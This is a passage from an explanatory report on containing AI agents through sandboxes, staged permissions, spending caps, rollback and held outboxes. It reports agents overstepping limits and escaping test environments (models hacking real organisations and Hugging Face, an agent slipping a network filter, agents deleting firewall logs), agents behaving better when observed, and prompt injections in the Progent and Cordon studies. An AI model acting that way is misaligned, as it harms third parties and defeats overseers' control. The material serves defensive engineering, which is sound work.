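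Reviewing changed files is too late if a command has already sent data out, and it doesn't help with an action that is fine in one project and forbidden in another. Adam and colleagues, also at Brown, therefore set separate limits for each tool call. Their system analyses a tool's code to find everything it could do to files or the network. The tool's developer wraps each of these operations in a small sandbox, and the analysis checks that none was missed. Each call then has its own policy, which might let the tool write only to one folder and block it from using the network. If a tool starts another program, the system holds that program's file changes and checks them when the program exits.

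Adam and colleagues tested this on three recorded coding sessions, each with an acceptable and a harmful version. Their system made the right decision in all six cases. Anthropic's sandbox, with one fixed policy, was right in three, the same score as no protection. The sandbox stopped a file from going to the wrong folder, but it also blocked a change to a startup file that the user had asked for and let two data leaks through. The comparison is a little unfair to the fixed sandbox, because the researchers gave their system the correct policy for every call. In practice, a person or another model would have to write those policies and could get them wrong.

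All of these systems control where an agent can make changes, but they don't check whether a permitted change is correct. Suppose an agent working on a billing program inside a virtual machine introduces a bug that would charge some customers twice, without touching a forbidden file or contacting a forbidden address. The harm begins when someone installs the program on the live system. The sandbox gives the company time to test the program first, but only a test that compares charges with orders will find the bug.

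### When agents got out of their test environments

A sandbox is only as protective as its configuration, and its designers make mistakes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its designs after failures at the boundaries between trusted and untrusted components and along permitted routes out of the sandbox. Anthropic still argues for firm limits on an agent's access to files and networks and on its runtime environment, rather than relying only on permission prompts or on the model to avoid harmful actions.

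More serious failures came to light in the summer of 2026, in tests of agents' hacking skills. Such tests are safe only if the agents can't reach real targets. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some dating back to April. Harmful software from one model ran on 15 systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) announced that the company had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters.

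OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Limiting what each agent could do alone would not have covered much of this activity.

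OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. This time OpenAI stopped the run and paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. It said it would resume training only when confident that additional safeguards were in place.

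## Granting permissions in stages

Some agents can't do their jobs inside a sandbox. An agent that issues refunds, for example, has to reach the live payment system, so its operator must decide how much authority to give it there and when to give it more.

### Five stages for a refund agent

Suppose an online shop wants an agent to handle refund claims. At first, the agent only reads orders and customers' messages and tells the staff what it would do. It can't pay anyone, but it can leak what it reads, such as by typing a customer's address into a web search. A read-only rule may also have gaps. In 77 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the rules covered an agent's built-in tools but not the commands it ran, so an agent that couldn't open a file with a tool could still open it with a command. Before giving the agent more permissions, the shop should test it on old claims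 whose correct outcome is known, and check the log for records that the agent had no reason to open.

In the second stage, the agent drafts the refund and the email to the customer, and an employee sends them. The main danger is that the employee sends a bad draft without reading it closely. The share of drafts that staff send unchanged therefore overstates the agent's accuracy. It helps to have employees decide a random sample of claims before they see the drafts, and to compare their decisions with the agent's.

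The agent then issues refunds itself, but on a copy of the shop's systems with pretend payments. The copy may differ from the real systems or still be connected to them. Agents may also behave better when they can tell they are being evaluated, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a guide the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other cyber security agencies. Before moving to the next stage, the agent should complete whole jobs correctly, including jobs where testers make a payment fail or change an order halfway through. The staff should also practise undoing its mistakes while no real money is at stake.

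In the fourth stage, the agent pays small refunds to real customers. Its errors now cost money, and many may be too small for anyone to notice individually. Before raising the limits, the shop needs a long enough record of checked refunds and a drill in which someone withdraws the agent's access and the agent stops. The drill matters because Summer Yue found she couldn't stop OpenClaw from her phone.

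Finally, the agent handles larger sums and other kinds of claim. Other people and programs may start to rely on its decisions, so a mistake can do more harm. The guide describes a hypothetical purchasing agent whose employer grants it broad access and reviews its permissions only once, at the start. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool the agent uses and gains enough access to change contracts and approve payments. So a company should keep reviewing an agent's permissions after the last planned increase, and take some away if the agent starts making mistakes.

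A company can roll out an agent in stages. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), suggests controlling the rollout by who uses the agent, which tools it has and which systems it can reach. The shop could start with experienced staff, well-vetted tools and low-risk internal systems. If it then changes one of these at a time, it will have a better idea of which change to reverse if errors appear.

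### Least privilege and short-lived credentials

*Least privilege* is the principle that an agent should have only the access it needs for its current task. For example, IMDA says a coding assistant that already has up-to-date software documentation may not need a web search tool.

In the six agencies' example of what happens without this limit, a company gives an agent permission to write anywhere on its computers so it can install security updates. An employee outside the IT department asks it to install an update and also to clean up the logs of the firewall, the system that filters network traffic. The agent deletes the logs, even though the employee doesn't have permission to delete them himself. Security engineers call this the *confused deputy* problem.

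The company could have protected the logs either by letting the agent write only to the folders that updates change, or by limiting each request to what the person making it was allowed to do. IMDA recommends the second limit as a rule of thumb: users shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves.

A *credential* is a password, key or similar proof that a program has permission to act. The payment system could issue the refund agent a new key for each claim, valid for ten minutes and for one refund of up to $50 on one order. This would be much safer than giving the agent one permanent key to the whole system. If the agent misread a message and tried to refund every customer, the system would reject all but one of the payments.

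The agencies recommend credentials that expire when the job is finished. They also recommend checking permission at every request, because an approval saved when the agent starts may remain in force after the reason for it has gone. Expiry limits how long a forgotten or stolen credential is useful, but a fast agent can do damage in ten minutes with a credential that allows too much. A credential that expires too early could also leave a job half finished, such as an order cancelled but not refunded.

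Separate credentials are also an easy way to keep test and live systems apart. If the live database rejects the test key, an agent that connects to the wrong database gets an error message instead of deleting real orders. This only works if the agent can't find the live key, so the key must not be in a file that the agent can read.

Many companies will find staged permissions hard to set up with their existing software. IMDA notes that current systems usually assign fixed permissions to a single person and work poorly when an agent acts for several users or creates other agents to help it.

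### Caps on number, value and rate

Even a narrow credential allows some mistakes, and a cap limits how much those mistakes can cost. Suppose the payment system lets the agent refund at most $50 at a time and 20 times an hour, and someone checks its work every four hours. The agent can misdirect at most

$50 × 20 × 4 = $4,000

between checks. This calculation assumes that every refund is wrong and that the shop recovers nothing, so it requires no estimate of how reliable the agent is.

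The bound depends on how the system counts refunds. If the hourly count resets on the hour, the four hours from 9:30 to 13:30 overlap five clock hours, and the agent could make 20 refunds in each, for a total of $5,000. Counting the refunds made in the previous 60 minutes avoids this. Giving each copy of the agent its own cap is a bigger mistake, because ten copies could then misdirect $40,000.

The person checking may also miss the problem. If each check has a 50% chance of finding it, an agent that misdirects the full amount each period will continue for two periods on average and lose $8,000.

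The shop can often lower the bound without hindering the agent much. If an ordinary refund is $12, the agent pays out no more than about $960 in a busy four-hour period. An additional cap of $1,200 on that total would rarely block legitimate refunds and would cut the maximum loss by 70%. Claims above a cap can go to an employee. After a product recall, though, the agent might use up its allowance in an hour and leave hundreds of customers waiting.

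Caps work well for refunds because each refund can do only limited damage. They are much less useful when a single action can do all the harm, such as deleting a database or sending a confidential file to a competitor. The only useful limit on those actions may be to forbid them or require a person to approve each one.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the agent has now made *n* refunds, and a thorough check found no errors. If each refund goes wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The *95% upper bound* on the error rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. An agent with a higher error rate would have produced a clean record less than one time in 20. Solving

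(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

After 1,000 clean refunds, the bound is therefore about 0.3%. At that error rate, the chance of at least one error in the next 1,000 refunds would be 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. The agent's actual error rate may be far lower. Even so, someone who initially considered every error rate from 0 to 100% equally likely would now put that chance at about 50%.

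Whether 0.3% is good enough depends on how much harm an error does. At 20 refunds an hour around the clock, the agent would make an average of 1.4 wrong refunds a day, costing at most $72. Many shops would accept that. If the agent were permanently deleting customers' accounts at the same pace, 1.4 wrong deletions a day would be terrible. Lowering the bound to 0.03% would take 10,000 clean actions, preferably on a test copy.

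The bound also holds only if the checks find every error. If they find only half, the bound after 1,000 refunds with no detected errors is about 0.6%. With perfect checks, a single error in the first 1,000 refunds raises the bound to about 0.47%.

### New tasks, model updates and shared faults

The 3/*n* rule applies to future work only if it resembles the past work. If only 12 of the 1,000 refunds were in a foreign currency, the relevant record for foreign-currency refunds is 12 clean trials, which are consistent with an error rate as high as 22%. Widening an agent's authority almost always creates this problem, because the purpose is to let it do things it hasn't done before. A thousand correct $20 refunds are weak evidence of how the agent will handle a $2,000 claim, where the evidence may be more complicated and the customer has more reason to lie.

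Attackers make the problem worse because they choose which cases to send the agent. If the agent always obeys instructions hidden in a photograph of a damaged product, but no customer has yet sent such a photograph, the fault can't appear in its record. Once somebody discovers the fault, they may exploit it in every claim they send.

A new version of the underlying model may also behave differently on the old tasks. Some later models in Liu and colleagues' tests were worse at stopping than their predecessors, so a shop can't assume that its agent will stop as reliably after an upgrade. Discarding all of the old record might be too strict, since successive versions often have a lot in common, but nobody has an exact way to decide how many of the old trials should still count. A cautious shop would rerun its tests and return the agent to tighter caps for a while.

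Running many copies of an agent produces a long record quickly, but much of it may be repetition. If 1,000 copies with the same model and instructions each process one refund on the same afternoon, a fault that appears only when the shop changes its prices at the end of the month would not show up in any of the results. It would then affect all the copies at once. A set of 1,000 trials made up of ten situations repeated 100 times may be worth little more than ten independent trials, for which the bound is 26%.

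Faults that affect many copies also make losses arrive together. If 1,000 copies each issue one refund per round, and an average of one refund in 1,000 is wrong, they might make about one mistake per round when their errors are independent. If they share a fault, they might make no mistakes for 999 rounds and 1,000 in the next. The long-run average is the same, but staff who can easily correct one wrong refund may not cope with 1,000 at once. A cap on the copies' combined refunds limits the damage in both cases.

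A clean record can also make automation bias worse, as IMDA warns, so the shop may check fewer refunds just as it raises the limits.

### Permissions that change with each task

Granting permissions in stages is a rather coarse control. Once an agent has permission to send emails, it can send them during every task, including tasks that don't require any. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that gives the agent different permissions for each task and changes them as the work proceeds.

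Each rule names a tool and limits its arguments. For example, a rule might allow chat messages only to a user called Alice. An ordinary program checks every tool call against the rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request, then proposes changes as the agent learns more. A second program, a logic solver, determines whether a change would let the agent do anything new. A change that only removes permissions takes effect immediately, but one that adds any needs approval.

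In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the instructions in an email from Alice. The first rules allow only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent mail to be posted in a workplace chat. This requires reading more emails and posting a message, so the system requests approval for both. One of the emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The agent tries to do so, but the system blocks the call because no rule allows the agent to send email. The agent then posts the summary.

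Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks in which attackers plant such instructions, with GPT-4o both acting as the agent and writing the rules. Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, which covers everyday banking, travel and office tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on Agent Security Bench. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. A cruder defence, which removed whole tools that a task didn't seem to need, stopped fewer attacks and prevented more legitimate work. This suggests that limits on arguments are worth the extra trouble.

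In these main tests, the system automatically approved every request for more permissions, to imitate a careless user, so the approval requirement can't explain the result. The attacks failed mostly because the model that wrote the rules didn't add permission for them. When a person reviewed the first rules and every expansion on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of the changes needed approval.

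Progent makes less difference with newer models. Only 6.8% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 without it, and 0.5% with it. Both benchmarks measure resistance to attackers, so they provide little evidence about mistakes agents make on their own. If the user's request is ambiguous, the model that writes the rules may misread it in the same way as the agent and allow the wrong action. The researchers also left out two attacks that steered the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. Permission rules help little against these attacks because the user did ask the agent to book a hotel.

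*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent on similar grounds. Progent's guarantees depend on the quality of its rules, and people make mistakes when they write rules by hand. The paper adds that malicious text in a tool's output might cause the system to loosen its own restrictions. Requiring approval for every expansion of permissions addresses this well, provided that the approver refuses the bad ones.

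### Official guidance

In the framework Singapore launched in January 2026, IMDA advises companies to consider how easily they could reverse an agent's actions before deciding whether an agent suits the job. They should then apply least privilege and give the agent its own identity, so that they can trace its actions and who is responsible for them. IMDA recommends human approval for unusual behaviour and for high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as payments and permanent deletions. It also suggests letting users set their own limits, such as a price above which the agent has to ask before buying.

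Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance with the framework is voluntary, but companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do. IMDA updated the framework in May with feedback from industry and case studies of companies that had applied it, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA Updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

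The guide by the six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom is also only advice, but it is stricter about what agents should do. IMDA discusses agents that make payments, whereas the six agencies say companies should use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information. They recommend increasing an agent's access gradually and withdrawing it after failures. They also say the system's designers or operators, never the agent itself, should decide which actions need human approval.

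Neither document specifies how many successful actions should earn an agent more authority, or how large its first spending cap should be. The omission is understandable, since a number that suits refunds would be reckless for deleting medical records. But it lets a company call almost any gradual rollout "phased", even one that moves from drafts to live payments after a good week. Until security standards and tests improve, the agencies advise companies to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

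## Rolling back changes to files, databases and systems

An agent with permission to change live records will sometimes fail halfway through a job. Suppose a customer returns a blue jacket and wants a green one. The shop's agent marks the order as exchanged, raises the stock of blue jackets from 14 to 15, and tries to lower the stock of green jackets by one. The third change fails because no green jackets remain and the database doesn't allow negative stock. If the first two changes stayed, the records would show an exchange that never took place.

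Databases prevent this with *transactions*, groups of changes that take effect either together or not at all. The agent opens a transaction, makes its changes and commits them. Before altering each record, the database writes the old and new values to a *log*. When the third change fails, the database reads the log backwards, resetting blue jackets to 14 and then the order to "delivered". Green jackets are still at zero, so all three records are as they were before the agent started.

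The log also protects against crashes. If the power fails halfway through a transaction, the database restarts, finds no commit for that transaction in the log, and puts the old values back. If the log does contain the commit but some changes hadn't reached the main files, the database writes the new values from the log to those files.

An agent gets this protection only if it uses transactions properly. Some databases cancel only the failed change and leave the transaction open, so the agent has to ask for a rollback. If it commits instead, the first two changes stay. A tool that commits after every command, like the SQLite tool that Waghmare and Sufi tested, turns the exchange into three separate transactions, so a failure in the third does not undo the first two.

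### Undoing a change after the commit

Until a transaction commits, the database normally hides its changes from everyone else, so nobody else can act on them. After the commit, the rollback command can no longer undo the changes, and other people may already have used the new values.

Operators can still return to a snapshot, but a snapshot of a whole database covers everybody's data. Suppose the shop takes one at 9:00, the agent corrupts some prices at 11:00, and an employee notices at 14:00. Restoring the snapshot removes the wrong prices along with five hours of customers' orders. If the shop has kept its log, it can then reapply the changes logged before 11:00. That recovers the first two hours of orders but not the last three.

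*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why an agent can rarely keep its whole job in one open transaction until someone has checked it. A database transaction usually lasts milliseconds, while an agent may spend minutes reasoning between steps. If the database locks every record the agent has read, everyone else has to wait. In the paper's tests, pairs of agents using locks got stuck waiting for each other an average of 0.81 times per run, and working in parallel saved almost no time. Many systems also have nowhere to keep a draft of the changes. For example, a command to a running cluster of computers takes effect as soon as it runs.

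### Preparing the undo before the action

CoAgent lets changes take effect at once but makes sure beforehand that it can reverse them. Each tool that changes something has three parts:

1. *Prepare* runs immediately before the action and saves whatever the undo will need in a temporary folder.
2. *Exec* carries out the action.
3. *Reverse* is a script that restores the earlier state. CoAgent can run it at any time until the agent's session commits.

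For some actions, the first part is trivial. If an agent increases the number of running copies of a program from three to five, *prepare* only has to save the number three.

Deleting a database is much harder to reverse. The command DROP DATABASE removes a database and all its tables, including the information needed to restore them. A language model asked to undo the command afterwards could create an empty database with the same name, but it couldn't work out, say, 40,000 customers' addresses. CoAgent's *prepare* step therefore copies the structure of the tables and every row in them, and *reverse* loads the copy.

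Even this undo has limits. The copy doesn't include orders that customers tried to place while the database was missing, and copying a very large database could take hours. CoAgent also empties the temporary folder when the session commits, so someone who discovers the mistake the next day can't use the copy. A few actions, such as paying someone or sending an email outside the company, can't be reversed. CoAgent ranks the agents at the start and holds back such an action until every agent ranked earlier has committed, because a later change by one of them might make the action wrong.

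Lyu and colleagues designed CoAgent for agents that work on the same data at the same time. It uses the reverse scripts to put changes in the right order. They tested it on ten pairs of tasks built to conflict, running each pair ten times. Without coordination, the agents reached a valid result in only 13% of runs. CoAgent's rate of valid results was within about five percentage points of the rate when the agents ran one after the other, and it was 1.4 times as fast. This is good evidence that the scripts work within a session of about a minute, but not that they can reverse an error that surfaces a week later.

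### Undoing a failed repair

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, use rollback so that an agent can try several repairs on a broken cloud service. One agent detects the fault, another diagnoses it, a third attempts a repair, and an undo agent reverses the attempt if it fails. STRATUS judges each attempt by the severity of the service's problems:

severity = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken service guarantees + *w*₃ × unhealthy machines

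The weights are positive, and severity is infinite if the whole system is down. STRATUS records the state of the system, runs up to 20 commands and recalculates the severity. It keeps the changes if the system is running and severity has not increased. Otherwise, the undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the latest.

Suppose severity starts at 15. One attempt shuts a program down to upgrade it, which raises severity to 22, and then restarts it, which lowers severity to 11. STRATUS keeps that change because only the severity at the end of the attempt counts. Another attempt also starts at 15 but installs a faulty version, which raises severity to 24 and then 30. The undo agent reverses the change, returning severity to 15. Since no attempt ends with severity higher than when it began, a series of attempts can't leave the system worse than it started.

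That conclusion depends on undoing changes exactly and on only one agent making changes at a time. STRATUS refuses actions that it can't undo, or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Cloud platforms make changes easier to undo, because an operator typically declares a desired state, such as "three copies of this program", and the platform works towards it. To undo a change, STRATUS declares the old state again. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that changes to data inside applications and interactions with the outside world remain difficult to undo perfectly.

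The guarantee applies only to the state between attempts, so the service's customers still experience the period when severity is 30. The formula also counts only alerts, broken guarantees and unhealthy machines. A repair that deleted old customer records might not affect any of these, in which case STRATUS would keep it.

With the model GPT-4o, STRATUS solved 9 of the 13 repair problems in a benchmark called AIOpsLab, compared with 6 for the next-best agent. With only one attempt per problem, it solved 2. With more attempts but no undo, so that each attempt began in whatever state the last had left behind, it solved 3. So nearly all of the benefit of retrying came from undoing the failed attempt first. The sample is small, though, and STRATUS took more than three times as long as the next-best agent.

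It also solved 9 of 18 problems in a second benchmark, ITBench, but that result is much less impressive. In eight problems, it relied on the simulated fault disappearing when the failing program restarted, whereas a real configuration error would usually remain.

A later test suggests that undo matters less with a stronger model. In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), some of whom also built STRATUS, tested STRATUS and Claude Code on 90 problems, 34 of them from the two earlier benchmarks. Both agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6. STRATUS repaired 78.5% of the failures and Claude Code repaired 75.6%. Clark and colleagues attribute STRATUS's result to undoing and retrying, but its lead was small and disappeared when they added brief, unrelated faults as a distraction. STRATUS then repaired 61.1%, while Claude Code repaired 76.3%.

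The researchers found that all the agents tended to pursue the first plausible fault they noticed, even if it was irrelevant. STRATUS's rule may have another weakness here, since an ill-timed, unrelated alert could make a good repair look like a failure and trigger the undo.

All of these services were simulations running on test systems, which is typical of the field. The review *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) reports that evidence for practices such as rollback comes mainly from code repositories and testbeds, and that only one study covers agent applications in production.

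### When someone else has edited the file

STRATUS avoids conflicts by letting only one agent make changes at a time, which an office can't easily do with its staff. In the experiment where restoring a snapshot erased a colleague's later work, Waghmare and Sufi also tried two more careful methods. One restored the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent did. The other, a *three-way merge*, compared the saved original, the agent's version and the current version to remove only the agent's edit.

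| Colleague's later edit | Restore whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| In another paragraph | Colleague's edit lost | File left alone | Agent's edit removed, colleague's kept |
| On the same line | Colleague's edit lost | File left alone | File left alone |

The results were the same for all four test files. Leaving the file alone doesn't complete the recovery, but it lets a person decide which text to keep.

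In Git, an undo removed the wrong change. After the agent saved a version of a project, a colleague saved another on top of it. The undo command steps back one version from the latest, so it removed the colleague's version from the branch and left the agent's in place. The colleague's file was still on disk. Checking that the agent's version was still the latest before undoing it prevented this error.

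In an SQLite database, an agent created a table and somebody else then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database exactly to its original state but also destroyed that row.

Making the undo conditional solves part of the problem. If an agent has changed a price from $20 to $25, the undo command can be "set the price to $20 if it is still $25". In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, such commands restored the right value even after someone had edited a different row. When someone had edited the same row, the commands did nothing, which preserved the newer value.

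The researchers made the edits one after another, so the experiments don't cover what happens when a colleague saves a file at the same instant as the rollback. They also chose the cases to test particular claims about recovery, so the results show that these conflicts can happen but not how often.

### Rewind, repair, replay

The computer scientists Aaron Brown and David Patterson had already tackled this problem for human operators. In *Undo for Operators* (2003), they built an email server that could recover from an operator's mistake without losing the mail that arrived afterwards. Recovery has three steps:

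1. *Rewind* returns the whole server to a point before the mistake.
2. *Repair* lets the operator fix the cause, for instance by correcting a filter that was deleting legitimate messages.
3. *Replay* repeats what users did after that point, such as receiving and filing messages, on the repaired server.

The server records users' actions as requests, such as "deliver this message to Ann", rather than as changes to particular files. Replaying the requests can therefore give a better result than the first time. With the corrected filter, for example, messages that had vanished now reach their recipients.

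Replay can also change something a user has already seen. If the operator installs a virus filter during the repair, a message Ann read this morning may no longer be in her inbox. Brown and Patterson's server could leave her a note explaining the difference, but it couldn't undo her having read the message.

Chen and colleagues cite this work for STRATUS's undo operator, but STRATUS reverses its own commands and tries another repair instead of replaying users' actions. Replay would be harder after an agent's mistake in a shared database. Someone would have to leave out the agent's wrong changes while keeping everyone else's, and some of the staff's changes may make sense only because of the agent's error. If an employee ordered 500 extra jackets because the agent had wrongly set the stock to zero, replaying the order would repeat an unnecessary purchase.

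### Changes that build on the mistake

The jackets are an example of a dependent change. Database engineers call it a *cascading rollback* when cancelling one transaction forces them to cancel others that used its results. Databases usually avoid this by preventing transactions from reading each other's uncommitted changes. This doesn't help once a mistake has been committed, and someone then has to find out who used the wrong data and what they did with it.

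Lyu and colleagues recorded an example on a live test cluster. One agent was repairing several services that ran a faulty version of a program. Another agent, preparing a trial release, copied one of those services just before the first agent repaired the original. Both agents reported success, and the faulty copy would have gone unnoticed until the trial began.

A standard method that cancels conflicting work made the second agent start again. CoAgent instead notified the agent that the version had changed. The agent worked out that only one setting in its copy was affected and corrected that setting. This took 6.4 seconds from the first agent's change, compared with about 29 seconds for starting again. But CoAgent relies on a complete record of what each agent has read, and on the agent's judgment about what matters. In 5 of 100 runs, an agent misjudged the relevance of a notification.

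An agent's memory can also contain errors that stem from other errors. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on agents that keep information from one session to the next, finds that when such an agent corrects a stored fact, it rarely re-examines the summaries, skills and commitments it derived from the old one. For example, if a user corrects her delivery address, the agent may still have a saved procedure that ships everything to the previous address.

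### Restoring an agent's memory

Rollback is the rarest capability in the research that Ding and colleagues reviewed. Of 435 works, 269 deal with retrieving stored information and 127 with updating it, but only 27 include any form of rollback. Those 27 cover three different things: restoring a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished job, and reversing an effect on the outside world. Ding and colleagues think the last, which matters most, is rarer still.

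Their selection centres on agents with lasting memory and isn't exhaustive, so it reflects research more than the capabilities of commercial products. Their explanation for the gap is persuasive, though. To reverse the consequences of a bad memory, an operator needs a record of which actions it led to and how to undo each one. The agent has to create that record when it acts. Benchmarks do little to encourage this, because they usually check whether an action achieved the task, not whether anyone could trace and reverse it later.

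Restoring an agent's memory to an earlier state doesn't undo what the agent has done since, and the agent may do it again. Suppose an agent pays a supplier at 10:05 and then crashes. The operator restarts it from a copy of its memory saved at 10:00. That copy lists the invoice as unpaid, so the agent pays it again.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested a closely related failure. In 12 simulated business tasks, such as renewing a subscription, the server carried out the agent's request but the confirmation never arrived. The agents completed 83.5% of runs without this fault, but with it they succeeded in only 46.7% of the runs they could otherwise complete. When the system simply retried after an error, it repeated an external effect in 53.3% of runs.

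Some actions can be repeated without harm, such as setting a customer's address to the same value, but creating an order twice produces two orders. To prevent such duplicates, programmers use an *idempotency key*, a label that stays the same when a program repeats a request, so that the server can recognise the repeat and ignore it. In the three tasks where the server checked these keys, they eliminated duplicates. But most of the simulated services didn't check them, so the duplicate rate across all 12 tasks fell only to 45.4%.

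Keeping a log on the agent's side barely helped, and duplicates still occurred in 51.7% of runs. The log recorded what the agent had sent, but it couldn't show whether the server had acted. An agent needs to check whether the server acted on the first request before it tries again, and not every service provides a way to do that.

The main experiment used two small models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Retries followed a fixed rule, so the results depend heavily on that rule as well as on the models' judgment. Sah and colleagues report that newer commercial models show the same gap between completing a task and recovering from a fault. Waghmare and Sufi describe ACRFence, a system that handles restarts more directly by recording irreversible effects and using the record to limit what a restored agent can retry.

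### Backups that fail with the original

Restoring lost data requires a copy that the mistake didn't reach. Many companies keep a *replica*, a second database that copies every change from the first within seconds. A replica is useful if a disk breaks, but if an agent deletes a table, the replica deletes it too.

The same credential can also give access to both a backup and the original. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a database and its backup each have a 1% chance of being destroyed in a given year. If the causes are independent, the chance of losing both that year is 1 in 10,000. If the agent's account can delete both, and a single mistaken command is the likely cause, the chance is closer to 1 in 100. Failed backups made some of the accidents discussed later much worse. The usual precaution is to store backups under a separate account and block the agent's account from changing or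 deleting them.

Separate credentials don't help if the backup contains the error. If an agent corrupts addresses and nobody notices for ten days, a company that keeps seven daily backups has seven copies of the wrong addresses. It needs to keep at least some backups for longer than its errors are likely to go unnoticed. It also needs to practise restoring them. Otherwise, it may discover only after an agent deletes a database that the database held the only key for decrypting the backups.

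## Delaying and compensating for effects on the outside world

A company that restores its database from a good backup still can't recall the emails its agent has sent since that backup. Engineers knew of this difficulty long before language models could use tools, and they call it the *output commit problem*. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues explain it in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* for groups of programs that regularly save their state and return to a saved state after a crash. If one program goes back to a point before it sent a message, the program that received the message has to go back too. Otherwise it would hold a message that the sender has no record of sending. But going back can't undo effects outside the programs, such as money a cash machine has given a customer or a page a printer has printed.

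The usual solution is to delay any output to the outside world until the system can recover the state that produced it, whatever fails later. A cash machine, for example, could save a record of a $100 withdrawal on storage that survives a crash, and only then release the notes. If it released the notes first and crashed before saving the record, it would restart with the old balance, and the customer could withdraw the same $100 again.

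Saving a record protects against crashes but not against an agent's mistakes. If an agent decides to email the wrong 40 people, the record preserves the wrong decision. The operator would have to hold the emails until a person or a program has judged them to be right, which can take much longer than writing the record to disk.

### Checking a whole task before releasing anything

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that holds back an agent's outgoing actions until it has checked the whole task. In the paper's example, an agent investigating an outage reads a program's logs, which contain a secret key. It then summarises the failures, writes a note on how to fix them and prepares a message for the engineers' Slack channel. Each step looks reasonable by itself, but the summary may carry the key into the message.

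Cordon handles the task in four stages:

1. The agent's changes to files go into a *shadow copy*, much like the holding area in YoloFS.
2. Messages and other outgoing actions wait in an *outbox*. Each entry lists the recipient, the content and the earlier results that the content came from.
3. Cordon checks the changed files, the waiting actions and the links between them against the company's rules. One rule forbids sending anything derived from a secret to an unauthorised recipient, even if the secret no longer appears word for word.
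4. If the task passes, Cordon applies the file changes and releases the messages. If it fails, Cordon discards both. When a rule calls for a person's approval, the approval covers only one action and one recipient, for a limited time.

If Cordon crashes during the release, it may have no record of whether the Slack message went out. Each outbox entry therefore has an idempotency key to prevent duplicates. Cordon resends a message that may have gone out only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. Otherwise, it records the available information so that someone can investigate.

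An idempotency key helps only if the server receiving it saves the key and the effect of the request in one step. If a bank's server saves a payment and crashes before saving the key, it will treat the retry as a new payment. *Agent libOS* (2026) lists saving both together among the mechanisms on which guarantees about external effects rely. An agent's operator usually can't add this mechanism to somebody else's server.

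### How well Cordon did

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each led an agent towards a harmful action. An unprotected agent took the harmful action in all 45. Adaptations of existing defences, such as sandboxes and filters on outgoing text, stopped 14 beforehand, detected 5 only afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. In one workflow, a routine-looking helper command would have added data to a file that controls remote access to the computer. In another, a clean-up command stayed inside its permitted folder but would have deleted more files than the rules allowed.

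The researchers built the workflows around risks that develop over several steps, which Cordon is designed to look for, and they also adapted the rival defences themselves. Each workflow faced only one of nine kinds of defence, so the 14 doesn't show how many a company would stop by using several together. Independent testers would probably find harmful tasks that Cordon lets through. For instance, an email with the wrong meeting time contains no secret and touches no sensitive file, and the researchers don't claim that Cordon checks whether what an agent says is correct.

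Cordon's checks don't seem to block much legitimate work. On harmless tasks from one standard benchmark, the agent succeeded 90.0% of the time with Cordon and 87.5% without it. On harmless tasks from a second, it succeeded 100% of the time with or without Cordon.

When the researchers made a task fail on purpose, Cordon undid the local changes in a median of 4.17 milliseconds over 15 trials. It is fast because it only has to throw away the shadow copy. The figure doesn't apply to a message that has left the outbox.

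Excluding waits for approval, the 45 workflows took 25% to 28% less time with Cordon than without it. Part of the saving came from stopping risky tasks before the agent reached the later steps, so a company whose tasks are mostly harmless would probably save less. Including the waits, a task took 31.4 seconds on average when the user approved every request, compared with 25.6 seconds without Cordon.

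*Agentic Transaction* (2026) defines a similar rule for any bounded task. The task commits only if it meets its conditions. Otherwise, the system rolls back or compensates for its effects so that no invalid effects remain. Since nobody can undo a disclosure, an agent that sends confidential emails needs something like an outbox to satisfy this rule.

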